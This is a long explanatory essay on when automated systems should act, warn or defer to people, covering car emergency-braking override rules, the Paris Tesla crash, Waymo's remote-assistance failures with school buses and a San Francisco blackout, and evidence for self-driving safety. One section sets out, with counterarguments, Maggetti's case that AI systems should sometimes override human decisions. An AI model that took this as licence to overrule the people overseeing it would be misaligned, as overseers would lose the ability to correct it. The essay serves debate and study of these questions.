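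The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, and both organisations helped develop the system. Still, a save is easier to establish in the air than on the road, because an investigator can calculate where an aircraft on a recorded path would have hit the ground. The number of saves doesn't show how often the system pulls up needlessly.

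The ground stays where it is, so Auto GCAS can calculate how long it can safely leave the pilot in control. A car can't wait in this way for a pedestrian behind a bus, because it can be sure of the pedestrian only once the person steps out, and by then it may be too late.

### Cancelling emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking in cars also acts late, but drivers can cancel it with controls they use for other purposes. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a draft for consultation, reproduces the main international rule, UN Regulation No. 152. The regulation requires that the driver be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking. Any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency can do this, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or operating the indicator. The manufacturer must give the testing body a list of the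 actions that count.

Switching the system off is harder by design. If a car lets the driver do so manually, it must require at least two deliberate actions and prevent it above 10 km/h. The system must come back on the next time the driver starts the car.

The regulation's braking requirements for pedestrians apply in good daylight, when the person is unobstructed and the situation is unambiguous. A car can therefore meet them without detecting anyone behind a bus. Under an older EU rule from 2012, *Requirements and tests for the type-approval of motor vehicles*, designers were to avoid automatic braking where the driver would not recognise an impending collision. Taken literally, this would discourage automatic braking for any hidden hazard.

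A fatal crash in Paris has since led French officials to question the accelerator's role. On the evening of 11 December 2021, an off-duty taxi driver was carrying three relatives in a Tesla. According to BEA-TT's *Note d'information sur l'avancement de l'enquête* (2024), an interim note by France's land transport accident investigators, the car was moving slowly when it suddenly accelerated and kept accelerating. OECD's *Tesla urged to revise emergency braking AI after fatal 2021 Paris crash* (2024) summarises later findings that the emergency braking had activated with no obstacle present and the driver reacted by pressing the accelerator. The crash killed a cyclist and injured other people.

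The investigators recommended that Tesla stop the accelerator from cancelling emergency braking. They also wanted France to propose removing from the UN regulation the driver's power to interrupt this braking. Tesla objected that drivers would no longer have adequate control.

If the braking was false, the override rule was a reason to cancel it. But the accelerator, which cancels the braking, also speeds up the car. Removing the override would prevent the accelerator from doing both, but drivers could then not stop false braking on a motorway with a lorry behind them. Although Tesla has an interest in avoiding a costly change, its owners' experience of phantom braking supports this part of its objection.

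The DGEC, the French government department responsible for vehicle rules, took a position between the two. It wrote that the driver had not realised the emergency braking was active, so a sudden press on the accelerator should not have cancelled it. It proposed that an override should require the driver to be aware of both the emergency and the braking. But a pedal sensor can't measure awareness, because a driver who sees an empty road and one who panics may press equally hard. A car could instead cancel the braking on the first press and add power only after the driver had released the accelerator and pressed it again, although this would delay a driver who needed to accelerate out of danger.

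France took the matter to a UN working party in September 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), the French representative said the country's authorities had received hundreds of reports. The carmakers' representative replied that pressing the accelerator was one way to suppress unwanted braking. He also pointed to the car's reported speed of 140 km/h in a city and questioned whether the regulation was the main cause of the crash. A new group began work in April 2026. Its terms of reference, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026), include studying whether cars can avoid false activation, with a revised regulation due by September 2028.

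### Whether a machine should ever overrule a person

Automatic emergency braking already lets cars overrule their drivers. NHTSA describes it as adding force when a driver brakes too gently. The US rule requires it in most new light vehicles from September 2029, though *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the government is preparing to propose a two-year delay. It is harder to decide whether a car should keep braking after its driver has tried to cancel.

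The argument for letting the system override the driver is that a driver beside the bus has only a second or two, can't see the hazard and doesn't know the false-alarm rate. Some drivers are also drunk, asleep or panicking. Maggetti argues that AI systems should have enough autonomy in specific contexts to question or even override human decisions, because this could reduce harm from error, negligence or malice. He also warns that machine-learning systems are opaque and unpredictable, so one with the power to prevent a catastrophe could also cause one.

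He builds thought experiments on two historical events, one that supports human override and one that counts against it. In 1983, a Soviet officer correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. In 1986, operators at Chernobyl ran a test with safety systems disabled, and a machine able to refuse their commands might have prevented the disaster.

The override rule helps explain the difference. In 1983, responding to a false alarm could have started a nuclear war. If that was ten times as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, the officer should have cancelled any response unless the probability of an attack was above 91%. For a car slowing beside a bus, the equivalent threshold was around 1% or lower. The case for letting a machine act without a human override is therefore much stronger when its action is easy to reverse and does little harm if it proves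 unnecessary, as with gentle braking usually, than when it fires a missile.

Even for braking, there are serious arguments for letting people override the system. Drivers make different mistakes from one another, but a software fault can affect every car that runs the same version. Tesla's drivers could cancel phantom braking long before the company changed the software. Without that ability, each false braking would have continued in traffic until the system ended it. People can also recognise situations that the designers never anticipated. But these arguments support an override only where the person can tell that something is wrong, so they are much weaker beside the bus than on an empty motorway.

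Having an override may make a person responsible even if they can't use it well. If the driver cancels correct braking and the car hits a pedestrian, the log will show that the driver overruled software that was right. If the driver instead accepts false braking and a lorry hits the car from behind, the log will show that the driver failed to intervene. The driver had no good way to tell the two situations apart. Maggetti cites experiments in which people blamed judges more for a mistaken sentence if the judges had used AI advice. Sentencing is very different from driving, but the result suggests that blame doesn't simply move to the machine when people rely on it.

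The controller at Überlingen was formally responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. He was working at two stations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. During maintenance that night, his screen no longer displayed the warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he didn't realise it was missing. A controller in Karlsruhe did get a warning, but could not reach him because the telephone connection had failed.

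The BFU concluded that one person could generally have handled the three aircraft the controller was directing, and that an instruction from him at least a minute earlier would have preserved the required separation. But once TCAS had instructed both crews, he was trying to direct one half of a manoeuvre without knowing about the other. The driver beside the bus may never get that earlier chance, because the car's braking can be the first sign that there is anything to decide.

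## When and how the system must tell the operator

How early an operator can hear of a danger depends on the lead time, the interval between the first usable evidence of a hazard and the moment of harm. Braking takes up part of it. A car that brakes evenly at deceleration *a* from speed *v* has to start *v* / (2*a*) seconds before it would otherwise reach the hazard. If *L* is the lead time, the budget for everything else is

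*B* = *L* − *v* / (2*a*).

Within that time, the system has to send its message, and the operator has to notice it, understand it, check it if possible, and act.

At 50 km/h, with the same hard braking as before (7 m/s²), the brakes need 1.0 second. A hazard 2 seconds ahead therefore leaves 1.0 second for the rest, which is too little for a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react but enough for an automated system that takes 0.2. The budget shrinks with speed:

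| Lead time | Budget at 50 km/h | Budget at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 1.0 s | None (0.4 s too late to stop) |
| 5 s | 4.0 s | 2.6 s |
| 20 s | 19.0 s | 17.6 s |

If the time available is shorter than the operator's reaction time, the system has to act and explain afterwards. If it is longer, the system can warn the operator and leave the action to them. Asking before acting takes the most time, because the system has to wait for an answer. It also requires a safe way to wait and a person who knows something the system doesn't. The driver beside the bus had no such knowledge, so asking would not have helped even if there had been more time.

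A car can gain time to warn or ask the operator by slowing down. With a hazard 40 m ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h has 1.9 seconds before it must brake to stop in time, compared with 4.2 seconds at 30 km/h. Gentle slowing usually does little harm even when it is unnecessary, so the software can often slow the car without permission and then use the extra seconds to warn or ask.

Very early warnings suit stationary hazards, such as a broken-down lorry round a bend. They are less useful when the hazard moves. A report from another vehicle might give 20 seconds' warning, but someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 28 m in that time, so the report is little help in predicting whether they will be in the lane when the car arrives.

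### How long a person needs

A driver who has been watching the road may react in 1.5 seconds, but one who has been reading messages takes longer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly people take control when they have to. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. People responded sooner when the situation was urgent and later when they were holding a device.

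At 50 km/h, an average driver needs a lead time of 3.7 seconds, which is 2.7 seconds plus one second for braking. A designer who allowed only that much would leave too little time for the many drivers who take longer.

Takeover time usually ends with the driver's first action, such as braking or turning the wheel, but understanding the scene takes longer. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judge their speeds. Placement stopped improving noticeably once the scenes lasted about 7 to 12 seconds, while speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds. The task was harder than driving in one respect, because a driver doesn't have to reconstruct the whole scene to avoid one car. Still,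 the results suggest that a driver who grasps the wheel after 2.7 seconds may not yet know whether the next lane is free.

Even a driver who is fully aware of the visible traffic would not know about a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. When the system asks the driver to take over because of a hidden hazard, the driver therefore has a harder task than in most takeover experiments, where they can look up and see the reason for the request, such as a stationary car ahead.

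### Before the action or after it

*Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared several timings for explanations. Its 32 participants rode in a simulated automated car that explained its actions beforehand, explained them afterwards, gave no explanation, or explained and then let the person approve or reject the action. Explanations before the action were associated with higher trust in the car and a stronger preference for it. The team found no difference in anxiety or mental workload.

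People therefore seem to like advance notice best, but a hazard 2 seconds ahead leaves no time for it. The experiment measured attitudes, so it doesn't show that advance notice helps drivers avoid collisions.

In *What and When to Explain?*, Gwangbin Kim and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on the road, using real vehicles and mixed-reality displays that overlaid graphics on the passenger's view. They varied what the graphics showed and whether they appeared all the time or only in risky situations. Showing what the car had detected improved passengers' trust, sense of safety and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental load, even when the display gave no reason for the car's actions. The team also found that an estimate of traffic risk could be used to decide when to show an explanation, which helped most when passengers already had too much information. Because the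 passengers had no duty to intervene, the study is weak evidence of how fast a supervising driver would act.

The form of a message affects how quickly people respond to it. In the studies that Bo Zhang and colleagues combined, people took over sooner after a sound or a vibration than after a purely visual request. That makes sense for a driver looking at a phone, who has to look up to see a lamp on the dashboard. But a tone or a vibrating seat conveys almost no detail. Speech conveys more but takes longer. At 150 words a minute, "pedestrian may step out on the right" lasts 2.8 seconds, which is longer than the lead time in the 2-second case. A head-up display, which projects an image onto the windscreen, could mark the edge of the bus where somebody may appear, so that the driver doesn't have to look down.

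When the driver has little time to react, it makes sense for the car to give a tone or vibration immediately, then mark where to look, and explain the reason in words once it has slowed.

### A channel to a remote assistant

A driverless car has to send its message to an assistant in an office. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant receives live pictures from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has perceived, and can rewind. They communicate mainly through questions that the car sends and the assistant answers, such as which lane a confusing row of cones closes. The assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. The software then decides whether to follow the advice.

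An assistant watching the car beside the bus would have seen a figure in the drawing but only a bus in the camera pictures, and rewinding wouldn't have helped much. If the software had prompted the assistant to say whether anybody was there, the assistant could only have repeated the software's own estimate.

Waymo wrote in a letter of 17 February 2026, released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), that it takes "a matter of seconds" on average from the request to the advice, including the time the human assistant needs to review the request and reply. Waymo adds that such requests are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time, and a delay of seconds would be too long for that anyway. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay of the connection at about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A round trip therefore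 takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and most of the remaining time is the assistant's review and reply.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats transmission delay as a serious risk. It found average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds and cites research in which 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. That concern applies to Tesla, whose remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 mph. It applies less when a car asks a remote operator about cones, because a tenth of a second makes little difference to an exchange that lasts several seconds. The report also acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

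How often the cars need help would be more useful to know, but all seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests isn't material, because its software resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. That is a fair point about how well the cars drive, but it doesn't show how many assistants the company needs when thousands of requests have to wait for a person.

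### A wrong answer in Austin

In Austin, Texas, Waymo cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children, and in at least one case a remote assistant's mistake contributed. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car came towards a loading bus shortly before 8 am on 12 January 2026 and stopped. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

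The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or explained why the assistant gave that answer. Markey's office wonders whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. The licence explanation looks unlikely, because the office itself says the Waymo assistants who don't need one are overseas. An ordinary transmission delay also looks unlikely, because the car was standing still, though the NTSB doesn't say how long the delay was that morning.

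The companies all told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the office cites this incident as a reason for doubt. The safeguard seems weak when the software is uncertain, which is when it needs to ask for help. Suppose the software puts the probability of active signals at 60%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. A "No" then lowers that probability to about 1.5%. If the software had started at 99.9%, the same answer would leave it at 91% and it could reject the advice, but it would have had little reason to ask.

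Even 1.5% can be too high a risk to drive on. If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the override rule puts the threshold at about 1%, so the car should stay where it is. It could ask a second assistant while it waits. (These probabilities are invented. Waymo hasn't published the ones its software computed.)

The assistant's error can't explain the whole series of incidents. Phil Koopman, a safety engineer and a sharp critic of the company, wrote *The Waymo School Bus Problem* before the NTSB released its findings. He counts dozens of incidents on video and says that in many of them the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. Those cars probably weren't waiting for an answer. In a December 2025 recall, Waymo said the software could stop the car for a bus, determine that the car was blocking the bus, and move off. Koopman objects that this doesn't match many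 of the videos either.

That recall covered 3,067 vehicles and came a month before the January incident, so the software update had not ended the problem. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a further case on 25 March. Koopman suggests, among other things, that the cars treat every stopped school bus as loading, whatever its signals show. Some cars would then wait unnecessarily, but no assistant could mistakenly tell one to pass.

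### Too many questions in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes requests confirmation from an assistant before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

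Waymo has not published how many requests arrived at once. The nearest figures are in its 30 January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's criteria of lasting two minutes or more and leaving the vehicle unable to proceed without outside help. The company notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Requests began to run well above their usual volume at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

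Several accounts of the hearing that followed mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), for instance, refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

A modest surge in requests can cause a backlog like this. Suppose 20 assistants are free and each answer takes 20 seconds, so they can handle 60 requests a minute. If 70 arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After 12 minutes, 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes two minutes to reach the front. The usual staffing works because cars in different places need help at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of them need help with the same problem at once. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants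 on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and first responders moved at least two of these. City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. They made 31 calls to its line for first responders, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and KQED reports that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Starting in July 2026, a California law required companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

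Asking before acting is safe only if waiting is safe, and stopping a car in the middle of a junction to wait is itself an action. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a system would properly count as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for help, or brings the car to a stop in what engineers call a minimal risk condition. He contrasts this with a vehicle that simply pauses. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes cars that pull over if they lose their connection to the assistants, but the company says the problem in San Francisco was slow answers.

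Waymo has since changed the system so that its staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests about dark signals. One person's decision about a district, made before most of the cars reach their junctions, now makes many of the hundreds of separate answers unnecessary. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests.

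### Deciding before the moment comes

Military writers have taken this idea furthest. White (2026), of the US Army War College, describes a shift from the traditional cycle, in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts, to one he calls "predict-act". The system predicts what is about to happen and gives the prediction a confidence score. If the score passes a threshold that people set beforehand, the system acts without waiting for a human decision. White says some defensive systems, such as the Phalanx gun and Iron Dome, already work this way because a threat can arrive faster than anyone can judge it.

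He wants commanders to set the threshold according to the situation. In an unclear crisis short of war, they should demand near-certainty, but in fast defensive fighting, where a delay could be fatal, they can accept less. As with the override rule, people can weigh the consequences better beforehand in a quiet office than in one second at the wheel.

White also warns that an enemy can feed a system false signals to provoke a predictable response, and that a model trained on the past will miss events unlike any in its data. Two automated systems can also trigger each other. His example is 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. He recommends circuit-breakers, restraint as the default under uncertainty, teams that try to fool their own side's software, and random exercises in which staff reconstruct by hand the reasoning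 behind a machine's plan.

A reader commenting on White's article objects that these safeguards come too late. The confidence score depends on choices about training data, labels, rewards and likely enemy behavior that people made months or years before the system went into use. If those choices taught the system to treat something odd as normal, the score won't reveal it. The person who sets the threshold is therefore relying on a score shaped by past situations to judge one that hasn't happened yet.

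A change in base rate can cause a large error. Suppose a system has learned from places where one moment in 1,000 contains a threat, and a commander sets the threshold at 90%. The system is then used where threats are ten times rarer, and nobody adjusts it. When it reports 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the true odds are about 0.9 to 1, which is 47%. That is still enough to justify gentle braking, but far below the 91% calculated for the 1983 missile warning. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also relied on criteria that others had set in advance.

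The objection applies to caution as well as to force. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of "an abundance of caution", and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The rule to stop and ask depended on somebody being free to answer, and Waymo kept it as the fleet grew.

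## Whether tested reliability can replace understanding

Anyone who sets such a rule in advance needs a reason to expect the software to behave well under it. That reason could be a long record of good results or knowledge of how the software reaches its decisions. Whether the record is enough on its own is an old dispute in medicine and a newer one in machine learning.

### Aspirin, asthma and stockings

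In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that where knowledge of causes is patchy, as in much of medicine, confirming that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining how it gets its answers. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. London wants a system's accuracy tested for a specific task and setting.

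A convincing explanation can also do harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were associated with sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, compared two of these drugs with a placebo. Sixty-three of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

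Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, takes the opposing side in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation added to an opaque model can't match the model in every case, because then the explanation would be the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody can tell which cases those are. She also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of previous arrests.

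*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case that supports her. Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one that people could read contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The rule would therefore have improved the model's score on an accuracy test that used the same records, but a hospital that relied on the prediction to send low-risk patients home would have endangered asthmatics.

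Defenders of London's view can reply that this was the wrong test, and that a trial of the model's effect on treatment would have exposed the problem. But that trial would have put asthmatics at risk. A car's log can be misleading in the same way. If the car avoids a crash by slowing down, the log shows no crash, which can make the situation look safer than it was.

Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to lidar. CW-Net's named concepts describe objects that other software has already detected, whereas raw laser returns have no labelled features such as "feet". Rudin also describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and this may suit hidden hazards better. A car could compare the trace under the bus with earlier traces whose outcomes later became clear. If forty of the fifty most similar traces had come from people, an engineer could use that result without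 being able to interpret the laser returns, but would still have to find out how the network measures similarity.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues ask whether people hold machines to a stricter standard than they hold each other. We accept a judge's stated reasons without asking how the judge's brain produced them. Those reasons can be wrong. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

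This is a good argument against demanding a full account of every number in a network, but it is weaker when the hazard is hidden. When a human driver says "I saw feet under the bus", a passenger can bend down and look, and can judge the claim from having the same kind of eyes and a lifetime's experience of how people misjudge things. The passenger can't check a lidar trace in any of these ways, and holding the machine to a stricter standard partly makes up for that. A machine can also meet a stricter standard more easily, because an engineer can rerun the same second of driving a thousand times with different lidar returns deleted, which nobody can do with a human driver.

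Users notice many of a system's errors one at a time, without statistics, when it reacts to things they can see. If they can't see what it reacts to, those errors also have to be found through its performance record. Collisions will reveal some of the hazards it missed, but needless slowdowns leave much less evidence.

### How many miles a claim needs

If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. The operator of a fleet that has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

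The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven. A fleet needs to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is below one per 100 million miles. When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that meeting this requirement would take about 20 years, assuming five miles per ride. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's driverless cars covered about 92 million miles in four metropolitan areas, a pace that would reach 300 million miles in 20 months.

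A single fatal crash raises the required mileage to about 474 million miles. In January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Whether this crash counts depends on whether the claim covers all crashes involving the self-driving car or only those it causes.

Showing that self-driving cars are modestly safer than human drivers takes far more driving than ruling out that they are much worse. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND (2016), who calculated that demonstrating reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

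### The driverless record so far

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
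| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Chance can't explain the gap, even though three serious crashes is a small number. If Waymo's true average over that distance were nearer nine, the reduction would still be about 85%. Waymo's figures to December 2025 gave a 92% reduction over 170.7 million miles, which also works out at three serious crashes. The later figures seem to add about 100 million miles and no serious crashes. Some recent crashes may be missing, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report before publication. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it says it hasn't driven far enough.

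The comparison group is everyone who drives passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo adjusts the comparison for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It also raises the human count of injury crashes to allow for those that nobody reported to the police. It doesn't do this for serious crashes, which if anything makes its cars look worse relative to human drivers.

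The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that companies had filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes in this group over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

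The result varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco figure may understate Waymo's advantage, because it compares Waymo cars driving mainly in the city itself with human drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland.

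IIHS had to use Waymo's own mileage data, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such comparisons with Waymo researchers. This limits the check's independence but is no reason to think the result is wrong. Teoh and colleagues also point out that 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Empty cars lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving, because they have no occupants to injure.

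Critics have focused on the source of the data and how little of it concerns severe crashes. Gizmodo objects that much comes from Waymo itself, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars keep to streets mapped in advance. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if the cars prove less dangerous. The IIHS study, published six months after his article, addresses part of the criticism, but only for Waymo. Nobody can calculate comparable rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

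The choice of comparison group also matters. Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have more crashes involving serious injury or death than New York's for-hire fleet, but Miller says this is simply wrong. Professional drivers would be a useful comparison, but Waymo says public data don't allow one across a range of outcomes. With numbers this small, the definition of a serious crash could also change the result. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police reported it as serious, which is stricter than using the severity a company first reported.

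For hidden hazards, the most informative result may be about rear-end collisions. Cars that often braked hard for nothing should get hit from behind more often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers were. That is decent indirect evidence that the cars don't often brake hard at false alarms, but gentle slowdowns beside empty buses would hardly affect the collision rate.

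### What an average leaves out

Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin dozens of times while the company's crash record kept improving. Those incidents hardly affected the crash rate, because an illegal pass counts towards it only if the car hits something. A reply in the comments under Koopman's post on the school buses calls the tension between average gains and specific unsafe behaviours central to the field.

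Even a perfect record is weak evidence about rare situations. Suppose the cars meet one kind of hidden hazard once every 10 million miles. In 271 million miles, they would have met it about 27 times. If they handled it correctly every time, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3/27, or 11%, so they could still be failing one time in ten. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, they would need 3,000 encounters without a failure, which would take 30 billion miles. At the rate the cars were driving in early 2026, that would take more than 160 years.

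Software updates cause a similar problem. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, which is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far. But the next passenger will ride with the current release. If Waymo replaced its software every two months, each version would drive about 31 million miles. Even if a version had no fatal crashes, that distance would only be enough to show that its fatal crash rate was below about 10 per 100 million miles, roughly ten times the human rate.

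Testing for less extreme outcomes takes far fewer miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would show that a new version does better than human drivers. Waymo's fleet drives that far in a month. Testing by results is therefore practical for common kinds of harm if the fleet is large and the public accepts testing on the road.

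For rarer kinds, engineers need a reason to count miles driven before an update. If they can show that the update changed only how the car parks, its earlier record with pedestrians still applies. If they retrained the whole network, that record may not apply, because a signal that used to make the car slow down may no longer do so. In London's example, aspirin remained the same compound year after year, so doctors could keep adding to its record.

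Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion from the engineering of critical systems, where the target is typically less than one failure in a billion occasions. No feasible amount of testing can show that a system meets this target, so engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of its design. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. They propose surrounding the learned part with simpler systems that limit the damage it can do. Waymo's onboard validation layer is one example.

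They acknowledge that such a guard often has to perceive the surroundings too, which usually takes more machine learning. In the bus example, a guard that relied on cameras would find no pedestrian, so it could not tell whether the lidar was right. It could still limit the response by allowing a gentle slowdown on weak evidence and requiring more evidence for an emergency stop. Setting those limits requires knowing how much harm each action would do if it turned out to be wrong, but not understanding the trace.

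### Testing in a simulated world

A simulator can produce 3,000 hidden pedestrians in an afternoon, but the test results apply to real streets only if the simulated signals resemble real ones in the ways that affect the car's decision. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model in safety-critical use. Early video benchmarks measured visual quality and smooth motion. Newer ones test whether generated scenes obey everyday physics, and leading models still fail at basic physical consistency.

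The difficulty is worse when a company uses the same world model for training and testing. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the world model understates how easily cars skid in rain. A car trained in it learns to drive too fast in rain, then passes the test because the test contains the same error.

A simulator could easily lose the trace under the bus in this way. Its lidar data could be right about the bus, the road and the visible people but leave out the few pulses that bounce underneath. A car trained on that data would learn that the gap under a bus contains no information, and its test score wouldn't suffer. If the simulator instead made the trace too clean, the car would seem better at detecting hidden people than it is, and running more simulated miles wouldn't correct either error.

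Engineers can check this cheaply by parking a real bus, having someone stand or walk behind it at measured positions, and comparing the recorded lidar returns with what the simulator generates for the same layout. They should also repeat the test with nobody behind the bus. Agreement would support using the simulator for this hazard but not for radar echoes off parked cars, which need their own test.

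A public agency may not be able to make such comparisons. The most useful simulator depends on private details of the sensors and software, so it often belongs to the company seeking approval. Zhang and colleagues therefore want independent evaluators to choose the test conditions as well as run the tests. They also want regulators to keep requiring rigorous field testing until better methods exist.

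### What the law asks for

The main rules for road vehicles mostly require evidence of safety before approval and records afterwards. None of them requires a car to explain to the people in it why it reacted to a hidden hazard.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to explain. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems, understand their limits, resist relying on them too much, and override or stop them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

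These articles don't apply directly to cars, because Article 2(2) leaves vehicles and aircraft to their own safety laws. Articles 107 and 109 only require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain future vehicle rules. Even if Article 14 did apply, a stop button would meet part of it but wouldn't help the driver beside the bus know when to press it.

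UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to record when the system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre, among other events. The software version must also be identifiable. An investigator can learn from this that the car braked hard at a certain moment, but not what it had detected. In January 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems. The draft adds requirements for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and for monitoring once the cars are in use.

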